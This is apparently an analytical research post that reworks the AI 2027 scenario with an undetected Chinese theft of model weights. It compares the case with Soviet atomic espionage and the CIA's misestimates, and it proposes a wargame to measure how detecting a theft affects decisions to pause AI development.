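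Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) use a formal model to analyse a related problem in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*. In the model, states race to use a dangerous new military technology, and each can move faster by giving up safety. Information about a rival's abilities can lower the risk if it shows that the states are far apart, because they then compete less, but it can raise the risk if it shows that they are close. By this reasoning, discovering a theft could make the race more dangerous than leaving it unnoticed if the discovery revealed a narrow gap.

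Unlike ordinary uncertainty, a hidden theft leaves only one side mistaken. China knows what it stole and roughly how good OpenBrain's models are, but OpenBrain doesn't know about the theft.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe conclude in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) that a state lagging in a race to develop a risky technology will often hold off using it until it catches up with the leader. This applies when the two states are only moderately hostile or the laggard isn't very capable. Stealing the leader's model would let the laggard catch up quickly, so it could start using a risky model while the victim, unaware of the theft, still assumes the laggard is waiting.

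A developer that has detected no theft can still estimate the chance that one took place. Suppose it initially puts the chance that China stole its weights between February and October at 50%. If half of all thefts are clumsy and half skilful, as in the earlier calculation from the workshop poll, about 15% stay hidden for eight months. If victims instead discover thefts either early or never, 53% stay hidden that long. Detecting nothing therefore lowers the developer's estimate from 50% to between 13% and 35%.

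Against a rival that keeps the same pace, a four-month pause would have a 13% to 35% chance of leaving the developer behind. A two-month pause would leave it at least level whether its true lead was two months or six. The developer could pause for two months first, use that time to learn more about its rival, and then decide whether to continue the pause.

### Seeing the progress without seeing the theft

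The main objection to this is that even if the victim never learns of the theft, it may still see how far the rival has come. The decision to pause depends on the size of the lead, regardless of how the rival narrowed it. If American intelligence reported in October that DeepCent was two months behind, the committee would have the same argument as in the original story, even if everyone believed that DeepCent had done the work itself.

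The objection is fairly strong in *AI 2027*, because the Americans have informants at DeepCent. In Dean's forecast, three DeepCent employees with access to its most important secrets are leaking them in December 2026, and one still is in April. China removes the last one in May. So for about three months after the theft, the United States probably has a source who could report that DeepCent is running an American model. The workshop participants were less confident about such sources, and gave a 31.7% chance that a Chinese government project with 200 top researchers would contain a foreign spy or someone being coerced.

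After May the Americans would have to rely on other signs. They could test the models that Chinese companies release, but this would show only the minimum DeepCent is capable of, since it can keep its best model to itself. They could estimate DeepCent's computing power by counting chips and power stations, but not how good its algorithms are. The scenario doesn't explain how American officials know in October that DeepCent is two months behind. Knowing about the theft would have helped, because a rival that stole Agent-2 in February must be at least as good as Agent-2 once it gets the model running.

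Reports on DeepCent's progress also can't fully replace detecting the theft. Officials who know how good DeepCent's models are can judge a pause correctly, but they have no reason to look for the gap in OpenBrain's network, so China can use it again. If they know only about the theft, they can close the gap and retaliate, but they have to guess how well DeepCent is using what it took.

### What American analysts knew about the Soviet bomb

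These kinds of knowledge are unusually easy to tell apart in the Soviet Union's theft of American atomic secrets in the 1940s. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist, joined the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb, in 1943 and passed its secrets to Moscow. At least four Soviet agents reported from the Los Alamos laboratory, according to a CIA history of Venona, the programme that decoded Soviet spies' telegrams.

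American analysts spent the next few years estimating when the Soviets would have a bomb. The table draws on Steury's *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005) and, for the last row, Burr (2009).

| Date of estimate | Expected date of the first Soviet bomb |
|---|---|
| October 1946 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| December 1947 | Doubtful before 1953, almost certainly not before 1951 |
| July 1948 | Most probably mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest |
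| 24 August 1949 | The same |
| 20 September 1949 | Most probably mid-1953 |

The Soviets tested their first bomb on 29 August 1949, three weeks before the last estimate was issued. The Americans had tested theirs in July 1945, so analysts who expected a Soviet bomb in mid-1953 thought the American lead was about eight years, when it was actually four. The CIA's director told Congress that the error was only "a few months", which is roughly true of the earliest date in the estimate but not of the most probable one.

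The analysts were wrong partly because they misjudged the Soviet uranium supply. The Soviet Union lacked high-grade ore, but it was mining poorer ore in the Urals that was good enough. The United States and Britain had bought up supplies elsewhere and restricted exports of equipment, and the analysts concluded that the shortage cancelled out whatever the Soviets had gained from spies and captured German scientists.

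There was evidence that the uranium figures were wrong. An informant at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was sending the Soviets 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, while the whole United States made three to five tons a year. Calcium of that purity had no use outside nuclear work. The quantity implied that the Soviets could be making up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month, more than their estimated reserves could support. Steury recounts that the analysts trusted the reserve estimate instead.

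A focus on chips could mislead analysts in the same way. An official who was sure that China lacked the computing power for a model as good as Agent-2 might dismiss an informant's report that it had one. Evidence of Soviet difficulties may also have encouraged complacency. The memorandum to the President in Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* says that in the summer of 1947 the Soviet leadership was seriously disturbed by the project's lack of progress. This may well have been true, but it didn't mean that the bomb was six years away.

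The Americans knew there were spies years before they identified Fuchs. In autumn 1945 Igor Gouzenko, a code clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected and revealed that Soviet intelligence had penetrated the Manhattan Project. The White House knew the outline by mid-November. In late 1946 the codebreaker Meredith Gardner read a 1944 Soviet telegram that listed leading atomic scientists. The FBI identified Fuchs only in September 1949, after the Soviet test. The British arrested him in February 1950, and a court sentenced him to 14 years in prison the next month, as British government historians recount in *What's the Context?* (2020). According to OSTI's *The Venona Intercepts*, a US Department of Energy history, the decoded telegrams exposed many spies between 1948 and 1951, several years after most of the thefts.

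The Americans discovered part of the theft early, but this did little to correct their estimates because the information didn't reach the right people. The CIA history reports that the agency saw little of what Gardner was finding, and that nobody has found clear evidence that President Truman ever heard of the decoded telegrams. In 1950, the CIA's analysts still thought the Soviets had gained nothing from their spies in the Manhattan Project. In the original AI 2027, by contrast, the White House hears of the theft the same morning and immediately understands what it means.

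Knowing about all the spying would not have fully corrected the analysts' estimate either. Burr estimates that the spying saved the Soviets a year or two, but the analysts were off by nearly four years. The analysts also underestimated what the Soviets could do on their own.

Physical evidence settled the question. On 3 September 1949, an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive dust on its filters. The dust set off the detection system's 112th alert, and natural events such as earthquakes had caused the previous 111. Training or running an AI model releases no comparable dust, so a rival's progress in AI could stay hidden for longer.

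The comparison is imperfect because atomic secrets are more like algorithmic secrets than weights. The Soviets still had to build reactors and factories before they had a weapon, while a thief can use a stolen model as soon as they can run it. The victim of a weight theft therefore has only weeks or months to correct its estimate, and the Americans failed to correct theirs in four years.

### When a thief would hide what it has

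According to Burr, Stalin kept the test secret because he didn't want to give the United States a reason to speed up its own nuclear programme. His fear was justified, because the loss of the American monopoly was one of the reasons for NSC 68, a 1950 policy paper that called for huge increases in military spending. After Truman announced the test, the Soviets didn't admit to it but tried to give the impression that they had had the bomb since 1947.

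In the altered story, China would have the same reason to stay silent and a second, because it could steal again as long as OpenBrain suspected nothing. It would probably release weaker models, keep the stolen one inside its isolated site and avoid using it for attacks that the Americans might recognise.

Keeping the theft secret becomes even more valuable to China as the October vote approaches. In the original story, China joins the European-led calls for a pause. If the Americans believe they are six months ahead, they may agree to pause alone, which would let DeepCent overtake them. A hidden theft would therefore give China a reason to support an American pause that it did not intend to join.

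If China wanted both countries to stop, it would do better to reveal how close behind it was. American officials who think China is far behind see little to gain from a treaty, but they might make concessions to get one if they knew the gap was two months. China could also reveal its progress to deter an attack, or to show that the American lead was too small to exploit. Judging by Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, though, this would risk frightening the Americans into racing harder.

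China could demonstrate a strong model without admitting the theft by saying that DeepCent had developed it, much as the Soviets encouraged a false date for their bomb. The Americans would then have a better estimate of the lead but might leave their network open to another theft.

A victim may also detect a theft and keep that secret. To protect Venona, the programme that decoded Soviet telegrams, prosecutors didn't use the telegrams in court, and Theodore Hall, one of the Los Alamos spies, never faced trial. Soviet intelligence learned of the programme anyway, through its own agents. If OpenBrain noticed a theft and said nothing, China might believe for a while that the theft had gone unnoticed, but a spy inside the company could tell it otherwise.

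### A game to measure what the alarm does

A wargame could test how much of this depends on someone noticing the theft. In each game, six to eight players would take the American roles, including the President, OpenBrain's chief executive and its heads of security and safety. They would play from February to October 2027 in monthly turns and finish by deciding how long to pause. A control team would play China from a fixed script so that every group faced the same rival.

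In an ordinary game, the control team would first decide whether each attempted theft succeeded, then decide each month whether the victim had discovered it, using different odds for clumsy and skilful thefts. It would keep both results in a log hidden from the players. To compare noticed and unnoticed thefts fairly, however, the control team would have to make the theft succeed in every game and choose which groups are alerted instead of rolling dice. It could pair groups with similar experience and toss a coin to decide which group in each pair is alerted.

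Half of the groups in each condition would also get an accurate intelligence report on DeepCent's progress, to test the main objection. If the lead is all that matters, the alarm should shorten the pause only in groups without the report. If groups with the report also choose a shorter pause after an alarm, the theft affects them in some other way, perhaps by making players angry or afraid of another theft.

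Before the final discussion, each player would privately write down an estimate of the lead. The control team would record these estimates, the length of the pause, and whether the group tightened security, authorised sabotage or took over other companies' chips. It could score twice the groups that received no report, once for a true lead of two months and once for six, because their players would have seen the same information either way. The first score would show how often the lack of a report led to too long a pause, and the second how often alarm led to a needless race.

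This test would require a large but feasible number of games. Suppose the pauses that groups choose have a standard deviation of two months, and the alarm shortens the pause by three months when there is no report but has no effect when there is one. Running 56 groups, 14 for each of the four combinations of alarm and report, would then give about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a smaller difference would take many more groups.

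Some precautions would matter as much as the numbers. Players who know AI 2027 will expect a theft in February, so the designers should change the names and dates. Every group should receive several false alarms and unrelated incidents, so that players don't read too much into a single warning or its absence. The facilitators who talk to the players shouldn't know which groups will hear the alarm until they have to deliver it.

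In further games, people could play China, to test whether they steal again after an apparent success and when they reveal what they have. The control team should tell them only what Chinese intelligence could observe, such as whether OpenBrain had closed any connections. Players who were told that nobody had noticed would choose a second theft far more easily than a real government would.
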